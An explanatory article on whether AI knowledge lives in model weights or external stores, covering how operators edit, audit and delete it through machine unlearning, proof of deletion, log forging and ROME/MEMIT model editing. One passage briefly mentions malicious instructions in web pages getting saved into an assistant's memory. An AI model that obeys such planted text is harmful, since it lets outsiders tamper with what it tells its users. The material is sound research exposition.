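# Memory in an AI system's weights or in a separate store: what operators can edit, audit and remove

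## The places an AI system can keep what it knows

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is built around a language model, a neural network that takes in text and computes, piece by piece, what text should follow. Ordinary software around the model passes messages in and out and often consults databases or files. Any of these parts can hold knowledge. The date of Napoleon's birth, 15 August 1769, may come from the network itself, a table of historical dates, an encyclopedia article that the software fetched a second earlier, or a line of program code. The user sees the same answer each time, but the source may matter a great deal to the operator, meaning the developer or company that runs the system and can change its parts. This is because sooner or later an operator will want to correct what the system holds, find out what is there, or remove some of it.

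### Knowledge in the weights

A neural network's weights, or parameters, are the numbers inside it that determine its output. A large model has billions of them, and training sets them all. The training software feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The software compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, then shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text.

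A model learns facts through changes to its weights during training, without anyone entering them. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) uses a sentence about Napoleon's birth as an example. When such a sentence appears in training, the changes make "1769" slightly more likely after similar openings. They also affect weights that the network uses for English grammar, other emperors and other dates in August. Researchers call what a model can recall from its weights alone its parametric memory.

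A model retains little from seeing a fact once in training. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers inserted invented facts into a model's training text and tracked the probability the model assigned to them. Knowledge built up through many small updates and decayed unless the fact appeared again. *LMEnt* (2025), which tracks mentions of people, places and things through a model's training text, found that the model learned facts in its first 20,000 training steps and afterwards both learned and forgot them, with the largest share learned in the last 20,000 steps.

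*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the number of times a fact occurs in the training text strongly predicts whether the model can recall it. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 14,000 questions about subjects of widely varying popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion weights answered 16% of the questions correctly, and the much larger GPT-3 answered 19%. Those models are old and the percentages have surely changed, but the pattern explains why a model can be relied on for Napoleon's birthday but not for that of one of his minor generals.

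The wording of the training text also affects how precisely a model recalls a fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared two ways of teaching new facts to models of 4 and 8 billion weights. Some models saw the same sentence repeatedly, while others saw restatements, question-and-answer pairs and consequences of the fact. After plain repetition, scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient marking than under strict marking, so the models' answers were often close but not exact. After varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points. A fact in the weights is thus closer to a tendency to produce certain words than to a copy of a sentence, and it can appear in response to one question but not another.

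### Knowledge in an external store

The alternative is to keep the text outside the network, in an external store such as a document collection, a database or a file of notes, and look it up when a question arrives. The standard technique for this is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which called the weights of its text generator the parametric memory and its index of documents the non-parametric memory.

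They began by cutting a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. An encoder, itself a small neural network, turned each passage into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the text and resembles the lists for texts on similar matters. When a question comes in, the system goes through four steps:

1. A second encoder turns the question into an embedding.
2. The software compares this embedding with the stored ones and picks the few passages that match best (5 or 10 during training).
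3. It joins each passage to the question to form the generator's input.
4. The generator writes an answer from that input.

In one version of the design, the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* is

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z),

where the sum runs over the retrieved passages *z*. The first factor expresses how well a passage matches the question, and it changes when someone changes the store. The second belongs to the generator, whose weights bring in whatever they absorbed during training. Many later systems drop the sum and simply paste the best passages in front of the question. Zhao and colleagues built a comparison system of this simpler kind, with four Wikipedia articles per question.

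Lewis and colleagues also tested whether the store determined the answers. They listed 82 positions, such as the presidency of Peru, whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. They then asked the same system about them with a Wikipedia index from each date, without retraining it in between. With the matching index, it named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the wrong index, it named 12% and 4%, respectively.

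Both parts of this design came from earlier work. Researchers had built "memory networks", which attend to an external memory but need training from scratch for a particular task, and two systems called ORQA and REALM had joined a pre-trained model to a learned retriever to extract answers from documents. Petroni and colleagues had shown in 2019 that a language model holds much world knowledge in its weights, and Roberts and colleagues showed in 2020 that a model could compete on factual questions without documents. Mallen and colleagues later compared knowledge in the weights with retrieved text. Retrieval helped so much with obscure subjects that a model with 2.7 billion weights outperformed GPT-3 on the least popular questions. On well-known subjects it sometimes made large models worse, because the retrieved passages could mislead them.

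### Context, caches and code

Retrieved passages reach the model through its context, the text it receives as input for one answer or session, which also includes the user's messages and the operator's instructions. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) calls this working memory and says it is stored mainly as key-value caches, intermediate numbers that the software keeps for text the model has already processed so that they don't have to be computed again. Context and caches normally last no longer than the session, but *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts internal states of this kind as a separate form of memory, "latent" memory, which can persist across interactions.

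An AI system can also keep what it knows in code. A programmer can write Napoleon's birthday into a program as a constant, but code more often holds know-how, such as a routine that converts dates from the French revolutionary calendar. Some systems write such routines for themselves, and Hu and colleagues mention recent frameworks that distil reusable tools from past tasks. Psychologists call learned skills procedural memory, and *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that psychologists' categories have become a default way of classifying memory in AI agents. These categories describe what a memory contains, not where it is stored, so procedural memory such as the calendar routine could equally well be stored in the weights or in a page of written instructions.

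### What chat assistants remember

As Loomba and Leong (2026) explain in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, when a chat assistant mentions an allergy that a user told it about a week earlier, it is almost always because the application saved a note and put it back into the context when the subject of dinner came up. The model's weights stay the same, though users may suppose that the model has learned something.

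OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 post, describes how ChatGPT's notes have changed. In April 2024, ChatGPT wrote short entries during a conversation, mostly when the user asked. From April 2025, a background process also drew on the user's past chats. The 2026 version relies on that process to write and update a description of the user, who can review a summary of it. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that Claude saves its memory as separate topics, which the user can open, change or delete, and searches old chats by retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Anthropic's programming assistant also uses stored notes. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, it starts each session with an empty context window and uses files of notes to carry knowledge over from the last session.

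Information from a conversation can still reach the weights later, through training. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* states that the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user has left that setting on.

### Editing, auditing, removing and tampering

Editing a system's memory means replacing one piece of stored knowledge with another while leaving the rest unchanged. Auditing it means finding out what the system has stored, where that knowledge came from and whether it affected a given answer. Removing a piece of knowledge means deleting it so that the system no longer holds it. Tampering is any unauthorized change to the memory.

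Editing, auditing and removing what an AI system knows are everyday operations when that knowledge is stored in files. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives Claude a directory of notes on the developer's own storage, with commands to view a file, replace a phrase in it or delete it. But viewing a note is only part of an audit, because the text may not show who wrote it or which answers it influenced.

A database can store Napoleon's birthday as a single row, which Zhao and colleagues would write as (Napoleon, birth date) → 15 August 1769. Suppose the digits have been swapped and the system gives the year as 1796. The operator can find the row and correct the year. This doesn't change any other rows, so the operator has to find separately any that were worked out from the wrong date, such as Napoleon's age at Waterloo. A network has no such row, but the operator can train the model further on the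 correct date or try to find and change the weights that matter most for it. Either way, the operator must then check that the model gives the new year when the question is phrased differently, that it also gives the correct age at Waterloo, and that its answers about other people's birthdays haven't changed.

An operator can audit the row by reading it, along with any note of its source and any log of lookups. Auditing the network mostly means asking it questions. A correct answer shows that the date is somewhere in the network, but the experiments with repeated sentences suggest that a wrong answer or a refusal doesn't show that it is absent.

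The row is easy to delete, but a backup may still contain it, and a biography elsewhere in the store may mention that Napoleon turned thirty in August 1799. To remove the date from the network, the operator can train a new model on text that lacks it, at the full cost of training, or adjust the existing model until it stops producing the date. Unlike a model trained without the date, the adjusted one may still contain it in a form that someone could recover with enough effort.

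To falsify a database row, an attacker needs permission to write to the database or a way to trick the system into writing the false entry itself. Loomba and Leong warn of malicious instructions in documents or web pages that end up among an assistant's saved memories. Tampering with what a network has learned requires access to its weights, or the chance to plant false sentences in the text that a future model will learn from.

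### Detachable and readable

The readable row outside the system differs from the unreadable numbers inside it in two ways. An operator can detach the row and still have a working system, and a person can read it. Hu and colleagues combine both properties in one category, "token-level" memory, which they define as discrete units outside the model's parameters that people can access and inspect, but many real memories have only one of these properties.

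| Where the knowledge lies | Can an operator detach it? | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Database or notes in plain text | Yes | Yes |
| Store of embeddings without the text | Yes | No |
| Adapter (a small set of extra weights added to a finished model) | Yes | No |
| The model's main weights | No | No |
| Program code | Usually not, since the system runs on it | Yes, with training |
| Context | Yes | Yes |
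| Key-value cache | Yes | No |

Lewis and colleagues wrote that people could read their system's memory because it was stored as raw text. They contrasted it with a system from the same period that retrieved a trained embedding for each person or thing. That system's memory was also external, but a person inspecting it would have seen only numbers.

Knowledge can also move between rows of the table. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) describes a method in which a model first makes predictions with retrieved evidence in its input. The method then trains a separate set of weights to shift the model's predictions without the evidence towards the ones it made with it. The main model stays unchanged, so an operator could presumably switch the added weights off, but nobody could read them to find out what knowledge they hold.

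The same fact is often stored in several places. When a system built by Lewis and colleagues wrote about Hemingway, a retrieved passage supplied the first word of the title *The Sun Also Rises*, but after that the system no longer depended on any particular passage. Given only the opening words, the generator completed the title from its weights. On one set of questions, the full system answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer. Deleting a passage may therefore leave the fact in the weights, and correcting a passage may not correct the answer, since Mallen and colleagues cite experiments in which models disregarded the retrieved text and answered from their weights. In chat assistants, a detail about a user can be stored in a saved memory, in the chat where it first came up and in an uploaded file, and OpenAI tells users to delete each one.

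Where a system keeps its knowledge also does not determine whether there is a record of how that knowledge was acquired or changed. Anthropic's memory for organisations is external and written in plain language, but it does not log the changes individual members make to their own entries. The model in *LMEnt* keeps its facts in unreadable weights, but its training text is on record, so researchers could count how often each fact appeared in training.

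Comparing a typical database with a typical network cannot show whether location itself matters, because the two also differ in readability, number of copies and record-keeping. The database has legible entries, often just one for each fact, and a log, while the network has none of these. If location matters in its own right, moving a fact out of the weights should help an operator even when the store consists of unreadable embeddings with five backups and no log. If it doesn't, a badly kept store may be no easier to govern than a network, and some of the effort that goes into moving knowledge out of the weights would be better spent on keeping track of it. The answer could also be different for tampering than for the operator's own changes, since an intruder can falsify a row as quickly as its owner can correct it.

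## Theory: what deletion means and what can be proved

An operator who deletes a row from a database can check the table to confirm that it is gone. Nobody can check a network's weights this way, so researchers define deletion by comparison with a model trained without the data. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves like that one. The data to be removed is called the forget set, and the rest of the training data is called the retain set.

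### The definition of unlearning

Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang introduced machine unlearning in 2015. In their method, as *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes it, the algorithm learned from a small number of sums computed from the training data, so removing a record meant updating the sums. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, point out that this works when what the algorithm will compute from the data is fixed in advance. That isn't the case for neural networks, where each update starts from the weights that all earlier updates produced, so one record affects every later update. In 2019, Antonio Ginart and colleagues stated the goal of deletion in terms of probability and met it for k-means, a simple method that sorts data points into clusters.

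Training starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, so two runs on the same text end with different weights. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore compare the distribution of models that results from training with a record and then unlearning it with the distribution that results from training without it. Unlearning is exact if the two distributions are identical. Retraining from scratch on the retain set achieves this by construction.

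Approximate unlearning accepts some difference between the distributions in exchange for speed. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, put a number on the difference. Their ε-certified removal requires that

e^(−ε) ≤ P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) / P(A(D∖x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε

*D* is the training data, *x* is the record to remove, and *D∖x* is the data without that record. *A* is the training procedure. *M* is the removal procedure, which takes the trained model, the data and the record, and returns a new model. *T* is any set of possible models, such as all those that give 1769 as the year of Napoleon's birth. The inequality has to hold for every *T*. *P* is the probability over the randomness in training and removal.

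With ε = 0, the two probabilities are equal and the removal is exact. With ε = 0.1, they differ by at most about 10%, but with ε = 5, one can be almost 150 times the other. A looser version, (ε, δ)-certified removal, requires P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D∖x) ∈ T) + δ, and the same inequality with the two probabilities exchanged. The small number δ limits how often the bound may fail.

Guo and colleagues show that it isn't enough for the new weights to lie close to those of a retrained model. For example, a simple regression may have a weight that is nonzero only if a particular record was in the training data. A removal procedure that shrinks this weight almost to zero brings the model very close to the retrained one, but anyone who sees that the weight isn't exactly zero knows that the record was there.

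For language models, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, use a definition based only on outputs. The unlearned model's answers should be distributed as closely as possible to those of a model retrained without the forget set. An operator can work towards this without changing the weights, for instance by adding an instruction to the input. Ren and colleagues therefore distinguish removal methods, which are meant to take knowledge out of the model, from suppression methods, which are meant to leave it in the model but keep it out of the answers. Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, make the same distinction and warn that people in law and policy often expect unlearning to achieve both removal and suppression. A fact that a model no longer shows may still be recoverable, and the output-based definition rules this out only if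 it covers every input that someone might try.

### Which models have a certificate

Guo and colleagues proved their guarantee for linear models, such as logistic regression, with a convex loss. A loss measures how badly a model fits its data, and a convex one is shaped like a bowl. With the regularization they add, which penalizes large weights, the bowl has a single lowest point. Training without the record therefore has one right answer, and the operator can estimate it from the old weights *w\** in a single step:

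w⁻ = w\* + H⁻¹Δ

Here Δ measures the deleted record's pull on the weights, and *H* describes the curvature of the loss on the remaining data. The step usually misses the minimum slightly, and the direction of the error could reveal the deleted record. To hide that direction, the operator must add a random term to the loss during the original training. For least-squares regression, the step is exact and no random term is needed. For other models, the bound on the error grows in proportion to the number of removals, so an operator with a steady stream of requests would presumably have to retrain eventually.

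Proofs of deletion that assume the loss has a single lowest point don't apply to deep neural networks, whose loss has many. According to *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026), most certified methods still require a convex loss or a single best solution, and only a handful of recent ones don't. Popular approximate methods for neural networks, such as training the model to do badly on the data to be forgotten, have no formal guarantee.

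### Sharded training

Bourtoule and colleagues found a way to do exact unlearning with less computation for any kind of model, if the operator plans for it before training. In their method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), the operator splits the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers, for example by majority vote. Each record belongs to one shard, so only one model learns from it. The operator also cuts each shard into slices, adds them to the training one at a time and saves the weights before adding each slice. To delete a record, the operator goes back to the weights saved before its slice was added and retrains that one model from there without the record.

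With 20 shards, one deletion means retraining on at most a twentieth of the data. A batch of requests usually requires more retraining because the requests can fall in different shards. A random request misses a given shard with probability 0.95, and *k* requests all miss it with probability 0.95^k, so *k* requests affect 20(1 − 0.95^k) shards on average.

| Random requests handled together | Shards to retrain, on average (of 20) |
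|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 6.7 |
| 18 | 12.1 |
| 60 | 19.1 |
| 100 | 19.9 |

If the operator handles 100 requests together, it retrains practically everything. Handling them one at a time takes 100 shard retrainings, which is as much work as five full training runs, compared with 100 full runs if the operator retrains the whole model after every request. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding saves time only while there are fewer than three requests per shard, whereas slicing always saves some time.

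In experiments with 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for 8 deletion requests on a dataset of purchases, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 requests on photographs of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and accuracy (counting an answer as correct if it was among the model's top five) fell by 19.45 points. Starting from an already trained model reduced the drop in accuracy to about 2 points, but an operator who does this can't use SISA to delete anything that the starting model learned.

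SISA is poorly suited to language models. Each of the 20 models would be trained on only a twentieth of the text, and every answer would require running all of them. Another problem is that SISA deletes records, whereas an operator may want to delete a fact. Napoleon's birthday surely occurs in documents in every shard, so removing it would mean finding all those documents and retraining all 20 models. Sarmasarkar and colleagues call exact unlearning largely impractical at scale.

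### Why weights alone can't prove removal

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argued in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that a regulator can't verify an operator's claim to have removed a record by examining the new weights, because training with the record and training without it can produce the same weights.

Thudi and colleagues argue that a dishonest operator can alter a training log so that it appears to document training without a particular record, while leaving the model's weights unchanged. They call this forging. At each step, training software takes a batch of examples and shifts the weights by the average of the changes computed for those examples. Different batches can have nearly the same average, so the operator can replace each batch in the log that contains the record with one that lacks it but shifts the weights almost equally.

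A verifier can check the log by recomputing each step. If *w*ᵢ are the weights before a step, *w*ᵢ₊₁ the logged weights after it, *B′* the substituted batch and *g* the training rule, the verifier accepts the step when

‖wᵢ₊₁ − g(wᵢ, B′)‖ ≤ t

The tolerance *t* allows for rounding, which makes even honest recomputations differ slightly. The variance of an average over *b* examples is proportional to 1/*b*, so larger batches from the same source have more similar averages. Thudi and colleagues prove that, for any tolerance above zero, the probability that a suitable substitute exists approaches 1 as the batches grow. They also tried forging on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, and got the error down to about 10⁻⁶ by drawing random batches of 1,000 examples and keeping the best.

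"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the procedure, so the most an operator can offer an auditor is evidence that it ran a particular algorithm. This fits the probabilistic definition, because one set of weights is a single draw, which is rarely enough to tell which of two similar distributions it came from.

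The result concerns proof to outsiders. An operator who honestly retrains without the record has removed it in the exact sense, whether or not anyone else can confirm it. A careful verifier might also detect a forgery. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured how much the outcome of a training step varies when someone reruns it, in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*. For a digit classifier of the same type, the difference was about 10⁻⁸ on the same graphics processor and 10⁻⁷ on a different one, so an error of 10⁻⁶ would stand out.

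When Suliman and colleagues forged entire batches, the errors were at least 10,000 times as large as the largest honest errors at standard precision. The gap narrowed when they forged a single record in a batch of 100 under bfloat16, a low-precision number format, and the forgery's error was sometimes no larger than honest noise. This exception matters because developers commonly train large models in bfloat16 and deletion requests often concern single records. However, the forger would still have to succeed at every step that used the record, and the errors varied widely during training. Verifiers may also reject an honest log from one processor if they use a tolerance suited to another. The largest network tested had 5.7 million weights, a tiny fraction of the number in a commercial language model.

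Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) proved in *The Measure of Deception* that the examples able to imitate a given record's effect within a small tolerance occupy a vanishingly small part of the space of possible data. A forger who draws ordinary examples at random will almost never find one, and examples built for the purpose would probably look odd enough for a statistical test to catch. A verifier needs the training log to detect either the poor imitation or the odd data.

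### Auditing the procedure

With cryptographic proofs, a verifier doesn't have to trust the log. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) describes a protocol in which the operator first proves that it trained the model on a dataset *D*. After a request to delete a record *d*, the operator proves that it ran the unlearning procedure correctly and that *d* isn't in the new dataset *D′*. The protocol worked for linear regression, logistic regression and neural networks. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a computation was correct without revealing the data behind it, and adds defences against two known ways of forging. Such a proof covers the record as submitted, so it would presumably still be valid if *D′* contained a paraphrase of *d*.

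Sarmasarkar and colleagues test the unlearning procedure by running it many times. In each run, they train a model on the retain set plus a random half of some candidate batches, and then unlearn that half. They then apply a statistical test to the unlearned model to guess which half was used. If the guesses are right more often than the claimed ε allows, the claim is false, and the number of correct guesses gives a lower bound on the true ε.

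One method's certificate holds for convex losses. On a small image classifier, whose loss isn't convex, the audit gave a lower bound on ε of 142.5, which makes the certificate meaningless there. Two methods with certificates valid for such networks passed. Passing is weak evidence, though, because one of them got a bound near zero even when its promised ε was 100,000, which guarantees almost nothing. The audit also takes dozens of rounds of training and unlearning, which is probably too expensive for a large language model.

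Most verification relies on the model's outputs, which are much easier to check. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) defends this choice by arguing that the retrained model used for comparison is often unknown or impossible to audit. Its proposed criterion, which an auditor can check from outputs alone, is that the outputs shouldn't reveal whether the examples came only from the retain set or from a mixture with the forget set. But *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) presents two attacks that exploit such checks. Outputs can look unlearned without a matching change inside the model, so an auditor who relies on them may mistake suppression for removal.

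*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) identifies a further conflict, between proving deletion and concealing what was deleted. To give a user evidence of deletion, an auditor comparing the model before and after deletion must find a measurable difference between forgotten and retained data. But an outsider could use the same difference to infer which records were once in the training data. None of the eleven methods in the study made the model forget the data while also preserving its other abilities, protecting against such outsiders and providing evidence of deletion. The paper proposes giving auditors internal access and hiding the difference from everyone else.

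### Why some facts have to be memorized

Because removal is hard, an operator may prefer to limit each record's influence during training. Differential privacy does this by adding carefully measured noise, which limits how much any single record can change the resulting model. Guo and colleagues note that a differentially private model already meets their definition of certified removal without any action by the operator, but that most such models lose considerable accuracy.

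Vitaly Feldman explained why some loss may be unavoidable in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020). He considered data with a long tail, in which many kinds of example are so rare that each occurs only once in the training set. Some of these examples are errors or oddities that will never recur, while others represent rare kinds that will. A learning algorithm can't tell them apart, so to do well on the rare kinds it has to fit all the one-off examples, including the useless ones. Feldman calls this memorization, meaning that the model gets an example right when it is in the training data but probably wouldn't otherwise.

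Simplified, his bound is

error ≥ best achievable error + τ · m

where *m* is the expected number of one-off training examples that the model gets wrong, and τ is the average probability that a kind seen once will turn up in a new case. With long-tailed data and *n* training examples, τ is on the order of 1/*n*. If a fifth of the examples are one-offs and a model gets all of them wrong, it can lose accuracy on the order of 20 percentage points.

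Feldman's theorem is about assigning examples to categories, but the need for memorization is, if anything, clearer for facts. A model that has learned a great deal about Napoleonic officers still can't deduce a minor general's birthday, so the date has to be stored somewhere.

The theorem doesn't determine where the information is stored, because its bound applies to whatever the learning procedure produces, which can include a table of examples. A system that looks up the general's birthday in a database can answer correctly without holding the date in its weights. Keeping rare facts out of the weights therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy as long as the system can use the store, but the system as a whole still holds the information, and someone still has to delete it from the store.

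### Deletion from a store

Guo and colleagues treat removal from a store as trivial, using the example of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which keeps all its training examples and labels a new case by the most similar ones. Deleting an example takes one short operation and achieves ε = 0. Retrieval by embedding works in much the same way, so deleting a passage and its embedding should leave the search as if the passage had never been there, provided that the encoder wasn't trained on it and the rest of the index wasn't affected by it.

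Real stores have copies and logs, and other people may have seen their contents. Sanjam Garg, Shafi Goldwasser and Prashant Vasudevan took these into account in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020). Suppose a person gives data to an organization and later asks for its deletion. Under their definition, the organization complies if its final internal state, together with everything outsiders have seen of its behaviour, is nearly the same as if the person had never contacted it.

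This extends the comparison behind unlearning from a model to everything the organization holds. The organization violates the condition if it keeps a forgotten backup, a log entry that names the person, or a model that retains traces of the data. It can fail even after perfect erasure if it showed the data to someone else beforehand.

The physical layout of a store can also reveal a deletion. If an assistant numbers its notes 1, 2 and 4, anyone who opens the file can guess that there was once a note 3. A data structure is history independent if its layout depends only on its current contents and perhaps some random choices, so that it shows no trace of deleted entries. An alphabetical list without gaps is a simple example. In 2001, Moni Naor and Vanessa Teague distinguished a weak form of this property, which protects against someone who inspects the memory once, from a strong form, which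 protects against someone who inspects it repeatedly.

Many practical stores lack this property. Databases often mark a row as deleted and reuse the space later. Some embedding indexes link each new entry to similar existing ones, so the links among the remaining entries can depend on a deleted entry. An operator can rebuild such an index from the remaining records, which usually takes far less compute than retraining a network.

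History independence conflicts with auditing, much as the evidence of unlearning does in *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs*. If a store keeps no trace of a deleted note, an inspector can't use it to find out that the note existed, who wrote it or when someone removed it. An operator who keeps a deletion log for inspectors has to protect that log as a sensitive store.

None of these definitions guarantees that a deleted fact will be impossible to work out. They all compare the system after deletion with one that never had the record, and that system may have the same fact from elsewhere. Deleting Napoleon's row can therefore be perfect deletion even if the biography that mentions his thirtieth birthday is still in the store. The same holds for a model retrained without one encyclopedia article but with a hundred others that give the date. To remove the fact itself, the operator has to decide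 which other records imply it and delete or alter those too, even if they are about something else.

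## Experiments on rewriting facts in the weights

If a model gives 1796 as the year of Napoleon's birth, its operator can train it further on the correct date, but this tends to disturb the model's other knowledge. Researchers have therefore developed model editing methods, which calculate a small change to a few weights to replace one fact. They test an edit on rephrased questions, on facts that depend on the new one and on facts that should stay the same.

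### Causal tracing

Current language models are transformers, networks that process text in layers. At each layer, the network holds a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. The layer's attention part adds information from earlier tokens to each state, and its feed-forward part adds the result of a computation on that token's state alone.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find out which states matter when a model recalls a fact. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

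1. In the first run, the model predicts "Seattle" and the software records every hidden state.
2. In the second run, the software adds random noise to the embeddings of the words "The Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the third run, the software adds the noise again but puts one of the recorded states back in its place. If "Seattle" becomes more probable again, that state carries information the model needs.

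Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. At that token, the feed-forward parts accounted for up to 6.6 points and the attention parts for 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward parts in the middle layers look up facts about the subject, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word.

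### How ROME rewrites one fact

Meng and colleagues tested this idea by building an editor, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats *W*, a weight matrix in one feed-forward part, as a lookup from keys to values. A key is a list of numbers that represents a subject, such as Napoleon. Multiplying *W* by the key gives a value, another list of numbers that carries what the model knows about him. ROME replaces *W* with

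W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

- *k* is the subject's key, averaged over many short random contexts so that it doesn't depend on the preceding words.
- *v* is the new value. ROME finds it by adjusting the output of the feed-forward part until the model gives the new answer, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Napoleon is a".
- *C* describes which keys are common in ordinary text. It equals KKᵀ, where the columns of *K* are keys, and ROME estimates it from a sample of Wikipedia. *C*⁻¹ is its inverse.
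- Λ is the gap between the new value and the current one, scaled so that W′k is exactly *v*.
- The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row. A column times a row gives a matrix of rank one, hence the editor's name.

In a small example, keys and values have two numbers each, and *C* and *W* are both the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. The key *k* = (1, 0) returns (1, 0), and the operator wants it to return *v* = (0, 1). The formula gives Λ = (−1, 1), and W′ has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). The edited key now returns (0, 1). The key (0, 1) has no overlap with *k* and still returns (0, 1). But the key (0.6, 0.8) partly overlaps with *k*, and it now returns (0, 1.4) instead of (0.6, 0.8). If the keys for Napoleon and his brother Joseph overlap in this way, an edit to one also changes what the model retrieves for the other.

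The matrix *C* limits such damage for common keys. Suppose (0.6, 0.8) is so frequent in ordinary text that *C* has the rows (4.24, 4.32) and (4.32, 6.76). After the same edit, this key returns about (0.51, 0.89), which is much closer to its old value. However, the key (0, 1) now returns about (0.64, 0.36), so protecting the common key damages the value stored for the rarer one. Real keys have thousands of numbers, so they can overlap less, but some overlap remains. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) argues that correlations between a model's internal representations are the main source of unwanted changes to other facts.

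Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false statements, such as the claim that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. They made each edit separately and checked whether the model then gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, did so for 99.9% of the edited statements and 99.1% of the paraphrases. They also tested neighbouring subjects, for which the old answer was still correct. GPT-J gave the old answer the higher probability in 78.9% of these cases, compared with 83.0% before editing. Fine-tuning, meaning ordinary further training on the new statement, did almost as well on paraphrases but left the correct answer more probable in only 10.3% of the neighbouring cases.

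A ROME edit works in only one direction. Changing the city in "The Space Needle is in" doesn't change the answer to a question about Seattle's best-known landmark. Changing that answer requires a separate edit. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) explain in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* that an ordinary model processes text from left to right, so when it reaches the subject's name, it hasn't yet processed what the sentence says about the subject. The edit's key represents the subject alone, and the edit creates no key for the answer.

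They report that published editors for left-to-right language models improved answers to reversed questions by less than 3 percentage points. They also edited diffusion language models, which fill in masked words anywhere in a text. Fitting an edit to many masked versions of a statement at once raised accuracy on reversed questions from 22.4% to 63.2% on one model and from 20.3% to 83.6% on another. However, most language models in use still work from left to right.

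### Many edits at once

ROME was a research tool for single facts. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) presented in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, calculates thousands of edits together. For one layer, it adds to the original matrix *W*₀ the change

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of *K*₁ are the keys of all the facts to edit, and the columns of *R* are the differences between their new values and their current ones. *C*₀ is the matrix *C* multiplied by a factor that sets how much weight the old knowledge gets relative to the new.

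*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME makes the model store the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT minimizes the total error over old and new facts. In the example with two numbers, if *C*₀ is the identity matrix, MEMIT makes the key (1, 0) return (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the old value and the new one. MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, six in GPT-J, to limit the change to any one layer.

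After MEMIT made 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, the new answer was more probable than the true one for 98.9% of the edited statements and 88.6% of their paraphrases. For statements about neighbouring subjects, which the edits should not affect, the true answer was more probable in 73.7% of cases, compared with 83.5% before editing. ROME, which made the edits one at a time, scored about 50% on all three measures. MEMIT took 7.4 hours, or less than 3 seconds per edit, without retraining the model, and the calculation could have run faster in parallel. Fine-tuning took 29 minutes, but the resulting model could no longer write normal text.

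### Whether tracing shows where to edit

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edits work best where causal tracing locates a fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Tracing placed many of these facts outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, but edits in the usual layers still worked. In layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the tracing result had a slightly negative correlation with edit success (−0.13), and in most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

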